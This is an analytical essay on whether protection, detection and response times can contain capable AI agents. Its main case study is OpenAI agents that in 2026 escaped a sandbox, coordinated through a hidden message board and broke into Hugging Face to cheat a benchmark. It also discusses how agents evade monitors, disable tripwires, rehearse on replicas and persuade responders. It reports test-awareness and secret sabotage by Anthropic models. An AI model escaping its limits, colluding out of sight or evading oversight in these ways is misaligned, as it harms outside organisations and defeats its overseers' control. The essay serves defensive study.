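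| 4.7 months | AISI's cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 117 hours |
| 4.2 months | METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 145 hours |
| 4 months | METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 160 hours |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and its tests can hardly settle the question because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, so the published horizons understate what the models can do.

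The human times are also uncertain, since AISI has only a few measured times for those six tasks and another expert might be faster or slower. The trend also comes from a small number of models. Leaving out any one of them puts the estimate made before Mythos Preview between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which supports the fit but doesn't show that the next model will follow it. AISI calls the exponential curve an imperfect model and not a prediction. METR's figures agree well with AISI's, but they cover general software work, and AISI chose the models and the 80% success rate for the comparison.

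Defenders could not keep up with a four-month doubling for long by adding human hours to a barrier. The 20-hour barrier would need to reach 1,280 hours after two years and 10,240 hours after three, and the latter is about five years of full-time work for one expert. Eight different 20-hour barriers in a row might count as 160 hours, but only if no single flaw lets the agent skip several of them.

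The formula also applies only to the chance of success, and an agent's speed has to be measured separately. An eightfold increase in the horizon doesn't mean that agents break a given barrier eight times as fast, so a defender shouldn't divide P by eight each year.

### How early a monitor notices

Detection time also needs to be measured. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon a monitor flags a coding agent that departs from its task in a harmful way, for example by copying out confidential data. Its dataset contains 9,429 records of agents at work and marks the exact step at which each misbehaving agent went wrong. The monitor sees one proposed step at a time, before the agent carries it out. The early intervention rate is the share of caught misbehaving runs in which the first alarm comes at the harmful step or up to three steps later. An alarm before the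 harmful step counts as a false alarm, even if the agent misbehaves later.

The main comparison used 108 misbehaving runs and 108 harmless ones.

| Monitor | Misbehaving runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model as judge | 95% | 0.89 | 6% |
| 847 pattern-matching rules | 86% | 0.23 | 78% |
| Rules first, AI judge for unclear cases | 76% | 0.40 | 44% |

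An alarm at a random step would score 0.24, so the pattern rules' alarms were not usefully timed, even though the rules flagged most of the misbehaving runs. The AI judge caught 85% of all misbehaving runs early, and the rules caught 20% (the product of the first two columns). The AI judge did worst on agents that gave themselves extra permissions, with an early intervention rate of 0.72.

False alarms could still make the better monitor less useful. In a collection where agents misbehave in 8.1% of runs, Felicia and colleagues calculate that about 60% of the AI judge's alarms would be genuine. If agents misbehaved in only one run in a thousand, the same error rates would produce nearly 59 false alarms for each true one, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did.

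AI models generated the records, which average under 13 steps, so the scores may not carry over to long runs or to agents that are trying to hide. The test also counts steps instead of minutes. Felicia and colleagues chose a three-step window for a person or an automatic switch to halt the agent. If each step takes five seconds, the window lasts 15 seconds, which is too short for most people to read the alarm and decide what to do. An alarm that comes one step after the agent deletes the only copy of a database is too late to prevent the loss.

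## Detection and response times in the AI agent incidents of 2026

AISI's simulated company had no defenders, so its tests could not measure detection or reaction against an AI agent. In 2026, agents got past real restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents provide times for P, D and R, though seldom all three for the same attack.

Most of the incidents also have two defenders. The developer runs the agents and wants to keep them inside a restricted environment, while the victim wants to keep them out of its systems. Each defender has its own protection time (P), detection time (D) and response time (R).

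The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They got out through that server and broke into Hugging Face in order to cheat on the test. (All clock times below are in UTC.)

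### The alarms before July

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traces the behaviour to May, when some training tasks turned out to be impossible without files that the agents could not reach. On 12 May an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at about that time, but in early July the people running incident response still didn't know about the notes or see why they mattered. In a large company, the detection time D therefore depends on which employee knows of the attack.

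The next alarm did reach the responders. At 20:15 on 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server, and on 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept their access until 5 July, when responders took the server offline after the agents had overloaded it. The detection time D was therefore at most 28 hours and the response time R about eight days. R might have been longer if the agents had not overloaded the server.

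An agent taking a hacking test is expected to probe machines, so the alarm looked like ordinary work, which helps explain the on-call staff's decision. The guards at Y-12 similarly mistook the hammering for maintenance. To tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking, the responder has to know which machines the agent was allowed to attack.

OpenAI rebuilt the server in the early hours of 6 July and blocked the routes that the agents had used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed at 12:56 that day, and one succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July. The repaired barrier held for about 35 hours after the first recorded attempt. This is a rare measurement of P for AI agents against a barrier in real use, but it is rough because OpenAI did not restart its hacking tests until 7 July, so the agents spent less than 35 hours working on the barrier.

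The agents kept some of their progress after the repair, unlike a safecracker after the combination is changed. OpenAI removed the old server and its messages, but it had trained its research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board. OpenAI thinks that rewards during training reinforced such improvised communication and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later. On 8 July, agents running that model set up a new message board.

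### The attack on Hugging Face

The times in this table come from OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's reconstruction. Schneier (2026) quotes the reconstruction at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, and noze (2026) summarises it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
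| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access across several internal clusters |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
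| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, source unknown |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alarm at OpenAI reports suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI commissioned two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

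Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Failures did little to hold the agents back, because one agent's success quickly became available to the rest. P here is therefore the time that Hugging Face held off a group with shared notes. Ten separate attempts by single agents, as in AISI's network test, would not have measured that time.

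It's hard to say when P ended because the investigators disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. If so, P ended on 12 July, when they copied private benchmark files. Wijk and colleagues, who studied the agents' written reasoning, think that the main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked in order to deceive it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents were trying to get around a check that did not exist, and P may never have run out.

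Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion on either reading. When an agent's goal is unclear, a defender does better to measure P up to the first harm, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* does with its time until harm. By 03:12 on 11 July, the agents had started building the attack that worked. They launched it at 04:35, and the first harm came at 04:38, so Hugging Face's barrier held for three minutes once the attack was ready. Preparing the attack took much longer, which fits Schneier's old objection to rating software in minutes. OpenAI had about 77 hours between its agents reaching the internet and the first harm to Hugging Face.

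### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the discovery "earlier this week" but gives no time. Staff had cut off the agents by the afternoon of Monday 13 July, so they probably learned of the attack that day or late on Sunday. The sum of detection time and response time (D + R) is known much more precisely than either part. The agents had 57 hours and 36 minutes inside Hugging Face's systems, from the first internal data to the last recovered action.

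Most of that time was probably detection time (D). According to noze, several of the company's monitoring systems issued warnings during the attack, but the warnings were neither given higher priority nor connected to one another. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly describes early probes that each fell below the threshold for passing an alarm on. An AI system that sorts alarms eventually connected the warnings. The attack also began on a Saturday, and 57 hours is close to the 64-hour weekend in Schwartau's example. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

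OpenAI took another week to find out that the agents were its own. Its report lists no alarm between 6 and 19 July, although its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, before the agent found a way around them. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

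The source of the attack became clear on 20 July. While investigating a different alarm, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. By 20 July, 12 days had passed since the agents reached the internet, nine since the first harm and four since the public announcement.

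Seen from OpenAI's side, the three terms were:

| Term | Measured from and to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| P | Agents reach the internet, until the first harm to Hugging Face | 77 hours |
| D | Agents reach the internet, until the alarm of 19 July | 276 hours |
| R | That alarm, until OpenAI begins to stop the runs | 5.6 hours |

The detection time, D, is a generous figure because the alarm of 19 July concerned other activity. Even so, D was the only term that was too long. With the same reaction time, any alarm before about 11 p.m. on 10 July would have let OpenAI begin to stop the runs before the agents got into Hugging Face. That was nearly three days after the agents first reached the internet.

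### What stopped the agents

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access, but the agents' activity had already declined. They carried out 7,677 of the recovered actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, and had completed about 94% of the total before the final day began. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. Some of the decline may therefore have been unrelated to defence, and the episode doesn't show how far the agents would have got if all their runs had continued.

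Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, whose safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models that AISI had tested, and ran it on the company's own computers. Hugging Face says that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. A defender can thus lose time to a restriction that doesn't bind the attacker, though nobody has published how much time Hugging Face lost.

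None of this stopped the agents at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. The monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday at OpenAI's head office in San Francisco.

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The alarm sounds |
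| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine beneath the package server |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the challenge that the test had set |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

By Schwartau's definition, the response was three minutes too late. This margin is even odder than the Louvre's 30 seconds because the agents' goal was harmless: OpenAI had asked them to solve the challenge. The agents did the damage on the way to that goal, much of it after the alarm. A response within two and a half hours would have protected the 956 secrets, which included credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

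R also depends on what counts as stopping the attack. OpenAI began to halt the runs after five and a half hours and had blocked new ones by 20 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The full response took ten days from the alarm. Unlike a burglar, an agent may be running in many copies, and the company has to find them all.

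### Three cases with fewer times

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public in September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's detection time (D) was between 44 and 74 days, well above Mandiant's median of 14 days for ordinary intrusions.

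Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A company may know of a breach for weeks before announcing it, so the gap of at least three months between the first test and the disclosure is not a detection time.

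OpenAI's next case apparently went better. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had announced the incident by 25 September. Without the times of the alarm and the shutdown, nobody can calculate the detection time (D) or the response time (R).

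| Case | Start | First alarm | Source identified | Containment | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, Anthropic's models | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent | 18 June | Unknown | August | Unknown | September |
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 27 June | During the inquiry that followed | 5 July | By 5 August |
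| Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents | 9 July, inside from 11 July | Acted on by 13 July, hour unknown | 20 July | 13 July at Hugging Face | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | By 17:37 that day | 19 to 29 July | By 5 August |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | Run stopped, hour unknown | By 25 September |

The barrier failed in every row because the table includes only agents that exceeded their limits. Among the cases with usable times, reaction was weaker than detection on the package server in June and, narrowly, on 19 July. Detection was weaker in the Hugging Face attack, for both the developer and the victim. Hugging Face is the only outside victim with a date for its own discovery, so the table can't show whether victims usually notice before developers do.

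More cases probably exist. OpenAI pieced together much of the history from May and June afterwards by reviewing old runs, and a developer that never does this will have less to report. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions further incidents, involving AISI and the company Irregular, that OpenAI described as separate from the Hugging Face one.

The attacks were skilful, but they are weak evidence about superhuman attackers. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, but the best human teams also do this, and nobody timed human experts against the same targets. Ordinary mistakes also helped the agents, such as the shared account with far too many permissions that gave them administrator access at Hugging Face, which noze considers more important than any of the unknown flaws. The agents' clearest advantages over a human gang were their number and their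 ability to try thousands of things over a weekend.

The cases also don't show how often AI products on public sale attack other systems. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. That would mean far fewer attacks, but it wouldn't make a barrier hold any longer once an attack had begun.

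### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that the company missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in its monitoring and governance. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI for computer crime, and thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

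The detection and response times support the critics about June, when a timely alarm reached people who could have stopped the run. They support the critics less about July, when there was no alarm for OpenAI's responders to mishandle. But the two failures are connected, because a fuller inquiry in June might have uncovered the message board, which would have given OpenAI a reason to watch for a new one when it restarted the tests.

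Outsiders cannot check all of this. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 records of agents at work, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so the dates on which its staff learned things come mainly from OpenAI's own account. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access that air-crash investigators get. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for sharing so much, and they stand by their conclusions.

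OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI had already studied this attack when it made the claim, and the monitor may still miss a new one.

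OpenAI's new rules for responders address R directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. A response that takes about an hour is far too slow to stop the final attack, which got into Hugging Face in three minutes, but easily fast enough to intervene during the 77 hours before it. The rule might not have changed the outcome in June, though, because the responders had already found the cause of the alarm and judged that the run could continue.

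## Which assumptions survive an attacker more capable than its testers

An agent better than every team that tested a barrier would make the timing inequality, P > D + R, much harder to satisfy than the agents at Hugging Face did, and few writers have worked out how. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, observes that existing classifications of attacks on agents have no category for time. Farhang and Grossklags modelled P, D and R with human attackers in mind. Researchers who write about confining AI usually ask whether a barrier can hold at all, and hardly any apply the inequality or the ratings used for safes directly.

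### Why a tested time is an upper bound

To know P, a defender must have considered the method that the attacker will use. Let M be the set of all methods that would defeat a barrier, and T(m) the time that method m takes a given attacker. An attacker who knows every method picks the quickest, so the true protection time is

P = the minimum of T(m) over all m in M

Testers can try only some of these methods. Call the ones they try S. The quickest break-in they can find is

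P_test = the minimum of T(m) over all m in S

Every method in S is also in M, so the minimum over M cannot be the larger of the two:

P ≤ P_test

Suppose testers get through a door in 40 minutes with a saw and 55 with a crowbar. P_test is the shorter time, 40 minutes. A new method can lower P_test but can't raise it. A method that takes three minutes would lower it to three, while one that takes 70 would leave it at 40.

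The derivation assumes that the attacker is at least as quick as the testers with the methods they tried, and that the test ended in a break-in. A label like TL-30 means only that nothing the testers tried worked within 30 minutes, so P_test is above 30 minutes, but P could be above or below 30.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating the chance that the next attack will use a new method. That chance is roughly the share of past attacks whose method appeared only once. If five of 50 test attacks each used a method that no other attack used, the chance is about 10%. But the rule works only if the next attacker resembles the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to a more capable agent.

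Repeating the old tests doesn't help much either. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's documents on the model, describes a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that testing tools had checked millions of times. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, its model GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

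Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, cite "Schneier's Law", that anyone can invent a security system they can't break themselves. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that people are able to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand a smarter-than-human attacker.

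One response is to use the capable agent as the tester. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was a main reason Anthropic released it through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. While such a restriction lasts, selected defenders can attack their own systems with a stronger model than most attackers have, which brings P_test closer to P. Testers with weaker models may do nearly as well. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models, though a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists.

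This reply doesn't apply to the developer's sandbox on the first day of testing a new model. Only older models have attacked that sandbox, so the new model is more capable than its testers.

### Proofs and physical limits

A proof can cover methods that nobody has tried. It starts from a precise description of the barrier and shows that no sequence of actions allowed by that description gets through, or that none gets through in less than a certain time. Such a proof would give a lower bound on P, which testing cannot do.

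Encryption gives an idea of how strong such a bound could be. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tried a billion billion of them a second would need about five trillion years to get through half. Skill doesn't help with blind guessing, but the figure applies only to that method, and nobody has proved that guessing is the quickest way to break the ciphers in common use. An attacker can also steal the key or find it exposed, as the agents at Hugging Face did with user credentials.

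A proof that a barrier holds applies only to the barrier as described, and the description may leave out a real computer's faulty parts and careless administrators. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that a superhuman AI might exploit unknown corner cases of physics, but they worry more about ordinary software flaws. They also point out that an air gap, although practical in a laboratory, doesn't protect the monitors, the hardware or the tests from an AI inside it.

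Containment is easier to prove for a small system with one narrow opening. Babcock and colleagues propose communication channels that provably prevent an AI from sending messages complex enough to manipulate the reader. *Thinking inside the box* examines an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this design poses considerable challenges. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests designing an AI and its container together if containing AI in general is too hard. All these designs give up some of the agent's usefulness to make its limits easier to establish.

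An opinion article in CyberScoop calls for a "deterministic fortress" around AI, with fixed rules for what may pass in and out. Schwartau's complaint was about walls whose strength nobody knew, and a proof answers that complaint for the part of the wall it describes. The assumption that attack methods are known survives if a proved or physical limit covers every route to the attacker's goal, including routes through stolen keys and helpful employees. An operator might achieve this for a single-purpose device. It is hard to imagine for a company's whole network, because the administrators don't have a complete list of the routes.

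### Alarms that are late, silent or disabled

An alarm can work properly and still sound too late, leaving less time than the response needs. Speed alone can cause this, as in the four-barrier example, where doubling the intruder's speed reduced the probability of interruption to zero. A patient agent could get the same result by doing everything that looks innocent first, over days if necessary, and saving the suspicious steps for the last few seconds. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until nobody could respond in time.

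The defender can move the sensor earlier and treat preparation as an attack, though this causes more false alarms. It works only if every route includes a recognisable step at least R before the attack ends. A defender who has not listed the routes can't be sure of this, so the assumption of an early alarm partly depends on the assumption of known methods.

An attack won't trigger an alarm if it doesn't look like an attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers pushed it to, although it was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security restrictions.

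Silence also makes the detection time, D, hard to measure. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, a detection time from staged attacks may not apply to real ones. The paper also cites AISI's sabotage experiments, in which the model didn't start sabotage unprompted. But when AISI gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued about twice as often as earlier models, mostly in secret.

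A monitor works better if it measures something the attack can't avoid. Although an agent can describe its plans however it likes, it has to use a connection to send out a file, and a separate machine can count the data on that connection.

The attacker may also disable the alarm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, proposed "tripwires", which detect dangerous behaviour and shut the AI down. In Schwartau's terms, a tripwire provides both D and R. Babcock and colleagues object that an AI with full control of its hardware might bypass or remove its tripwires. They propose putting security boundaries inside the container, which could keep the AI from reaching the tripwires and from learning what they are. This is a practical concern, since the secrets stolen at OpenAI in July included credentials for the monitoring tool.

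A defender can have the sensor send a signal every ten seconds and treat a missing signal as an attack. The defender then detects a cut line in about ten seconds, unless the attacker can forge the signal. The monitor's clock needs protection too. In the experiments for *Ring-0 by Default*, an AI agent accepted a forged time from one of its tools in all 15 runs, and a monitor built on such an agent could put events in the wrong order. *Ring-0 by Default* recommends using a clock that the monitored program cannot set and running time-dependent checks outside the AI model. The assumption that the attacker can't reach the alarm therefore survives if the sensor, its credentials and its clock are on equipment that the agent cannot control.

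### Speed, strength and willingness

People have to read and understand an alarm before they can respond, so they are too slow to stop a fast enough agent. Software can respond faster. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that handles incidents while an AI agent is still running. Its checks took a small fraction of the run. Its responses used tools to restore the agent's working environment and typically took about as long as the agent's own work. *AIR* warns against comparing these times with the dwell times in breach reports, because its times cover single steps, not whole intrusions. Even so, a response time (R) on the same scale as the agent's run is far more useful here than one that depends on whether a person is available.

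The response must also be strong enough to stop every copy of an AI agent. If an automatic switch ends one copy while another keeps running elsewhere, the attack continues even though the alarm and the switch both worked. Cutting the power to a whole data centre is cruder but stronger, since it also stops copies that the responders don't know about. It works as long as all the copies are in that data centre.

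It is harder to ensure that a person who can stop the agent will choose to do so. A superhuman agent might be able to talk them out of it. In Yudkowsky's informal "AI box" experiments, one person played a confined AI and tried to persuade another to release it. Babcock and colleagues cite these experiments as a sign that human factors make confinement difficult.

The evidence on persuasion is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

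The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
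| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap without closing it. (The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their own round of the experiment, so the last row does not add up to quite the same total as the others.)

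The AI's lead over the coached debaters did fall to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

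In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Five to ten months later, the AI's shift of 12.9 points had dropped to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is more reassuring for elections than for alarms, because an agent that persuades a responder to wait needs the effect to last only until P runs out.

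Still, the experiments are indirect evidence about responders. The participants were untrained volunteers in online surveys who had little at stake and had not been told to distrust their partner. A thirteen-point change in their political opinions can't be converted into a probability that an engineer will leave an agent running.

Responders may also hold back without any persuasion, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found a reason to dismiss each incident. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs and no common framework for responding to them. Without an agreed rule, a tired engineer has to decide whether a possible danger justifies interrupting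 work.

The best remedy is to decide beforehand when to shut the agent down. If a written rule requires stopping the run when a certain alarm goes off, and the responder doesn't talk with the agent, the agent has little chance to persuade anyone. Slowing the agent's messages is less effective, since the slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached champions. The assumption about the response holds if the shutdown is automatic, reaches every copy, and doesn't require anyone to be convinced at the time.

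### Copies and rehearsals

Ten copies searching independently for a flaw are like one attacker ten times as fast, but copies help less with a job whose parts depend on one another. Suppose a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest perfectly. If one agent needs time T, then n agents need

T × (s + (1 − s)/n)

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing. If a tenth of the work in a 20-hour attack must be done in sequence, the attack takes 3.8 hours with ten copies, 2.2 hours with a hundred, and at least two hours with any number. A defender can therefore tolerate unlimited copies if the part that can't be divided takes longer than D + R, though a more capable agent may shorten that part too.

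Rehearsal on a replica of the barrier is probably the greater threat. If the barrier takes 20 hours to defeat and an agent can do 19 hours of that work on the replica, P for the real barrier is one hour. The agent has also made its mistakes where they couldn't set off an alarm. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) makes a related point about speed and scale, that people have long assumed they have time to patch a system after someone discovers a flaw.

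The operator has some control here, because agents run on computers that somebody pays for. A comment on *That Alien Message*, a story in which the thinkers have centuries to work on an escape, objects that a real AI has only the computing power that people give it and can't run unlimited experiments. This objection applies well to an agent in its developer's data centre, as long as the developer tracks how much computing power the agent uses, but poorly to an outside attacker with an open-weight model and rented machines.

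A limit on the number of agents also needs a limit on communication between them, because they may share their findings, as they did in OpenAI's July tests.

Defenders can also make rehearsal less useful by combining barriers of different kinds, as Babcock and colleagues recommend, so that a flaw in one doesn't defeat the rest. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of having found a quick way through any given type of barrier. It then has a 20% chance of getting quickly through three identical barriers, but only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) if the three are of different types and their flaws are independent. For a single highly skilled agent, the chance is probably somewhere between these figures, because whatever makes it good at defeating one type may help with the others.

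### What stopping the attack can restore

The last assumption is that stopping the attack undoes or limits the loss. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe two incidents with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, a user asked the model to end a single evaluation job and it shut down others too. The operator can restart those jobs and lose perhaps some hours of computing. In the other, the model posted internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. The operator can take down the page, but nobody can recall copies that other people may have already made.

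The two kinds of loss need different measurements of P. If an agent deletes a thousand records a minute and the company has a backup from the previous hour, stopping the agent after ten minutes instead of five makes little difference, and a late response is still worthwhile. For a confidential file, P ends when the first complete copy leaves. A later response can prevent the theft of other files but can't make that one confidential again.

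Stolen passwords are in between. Replacing a password makes the stolen copy useless, as when Hugging Face cancelled its exposed credentials, but it doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it.

The assumption that losses are limited holds for damage the operator can repair from backups the agent can't reach. If a capable agent can reach the backups, it could delete them first and make a reversible loss permanent. The assumption fails for secrets, because the defender has to stop the agent before the first copy leaves. The most troubling copy would be of the agent itself. If its weights reach a computer the operator doesn't control, the operator can no longer limit the number of copies or switch them off, so several assumptions fail at once.

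### One skill that changes every term

Analysts can examine the assumptions one at a time, but an attacker's skill doesn't affect them one at a time. An agent that understands a computer system deeply can get through its barriers sooner, leave fewer traces in its records and hide copies where responders won't look. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes the connection for Mythos Preview, whose strength in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it "more capable at working around restrictions". (Anthropic put the overall risk from the model at very low, but higher than for earlier models.)

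Separate tests can be misleading. In an invented example, a barrier holds for 60 minutes, detection takes 5 and reaction takes 10. The attacker is an agent three times as good as the testers at everything.

| What the defender allows for | P | D | R | P − D − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original testers | 60 min | 5 min | 10 min | 45 min |
| A faster break-in only | 20 min | 5 min | 10 min | 5 min |
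| Slower detection only | 60 min | 15 min | 10 min | 35 min |
| A slower reaction only | 60 min | 5 min | 30 min | 25 min |
| All three together | 20 min | 15 min | 30 min | −25 min |

The defence passes each separate test and fails the combined one by 25 minutes. In general, let a skill factor k divide P and multiply both D and R. The defence holds while P/k > k(D + R), which means

k < √(P/(D + R))

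Here P is four times D + R, so the defender is safe against an agent up to twice as skilled, because the limit is the square root of that ratio, not the ratio itself. The same dependence rules out the simple formula for independent clocks, which would give an overly optimistic answer.

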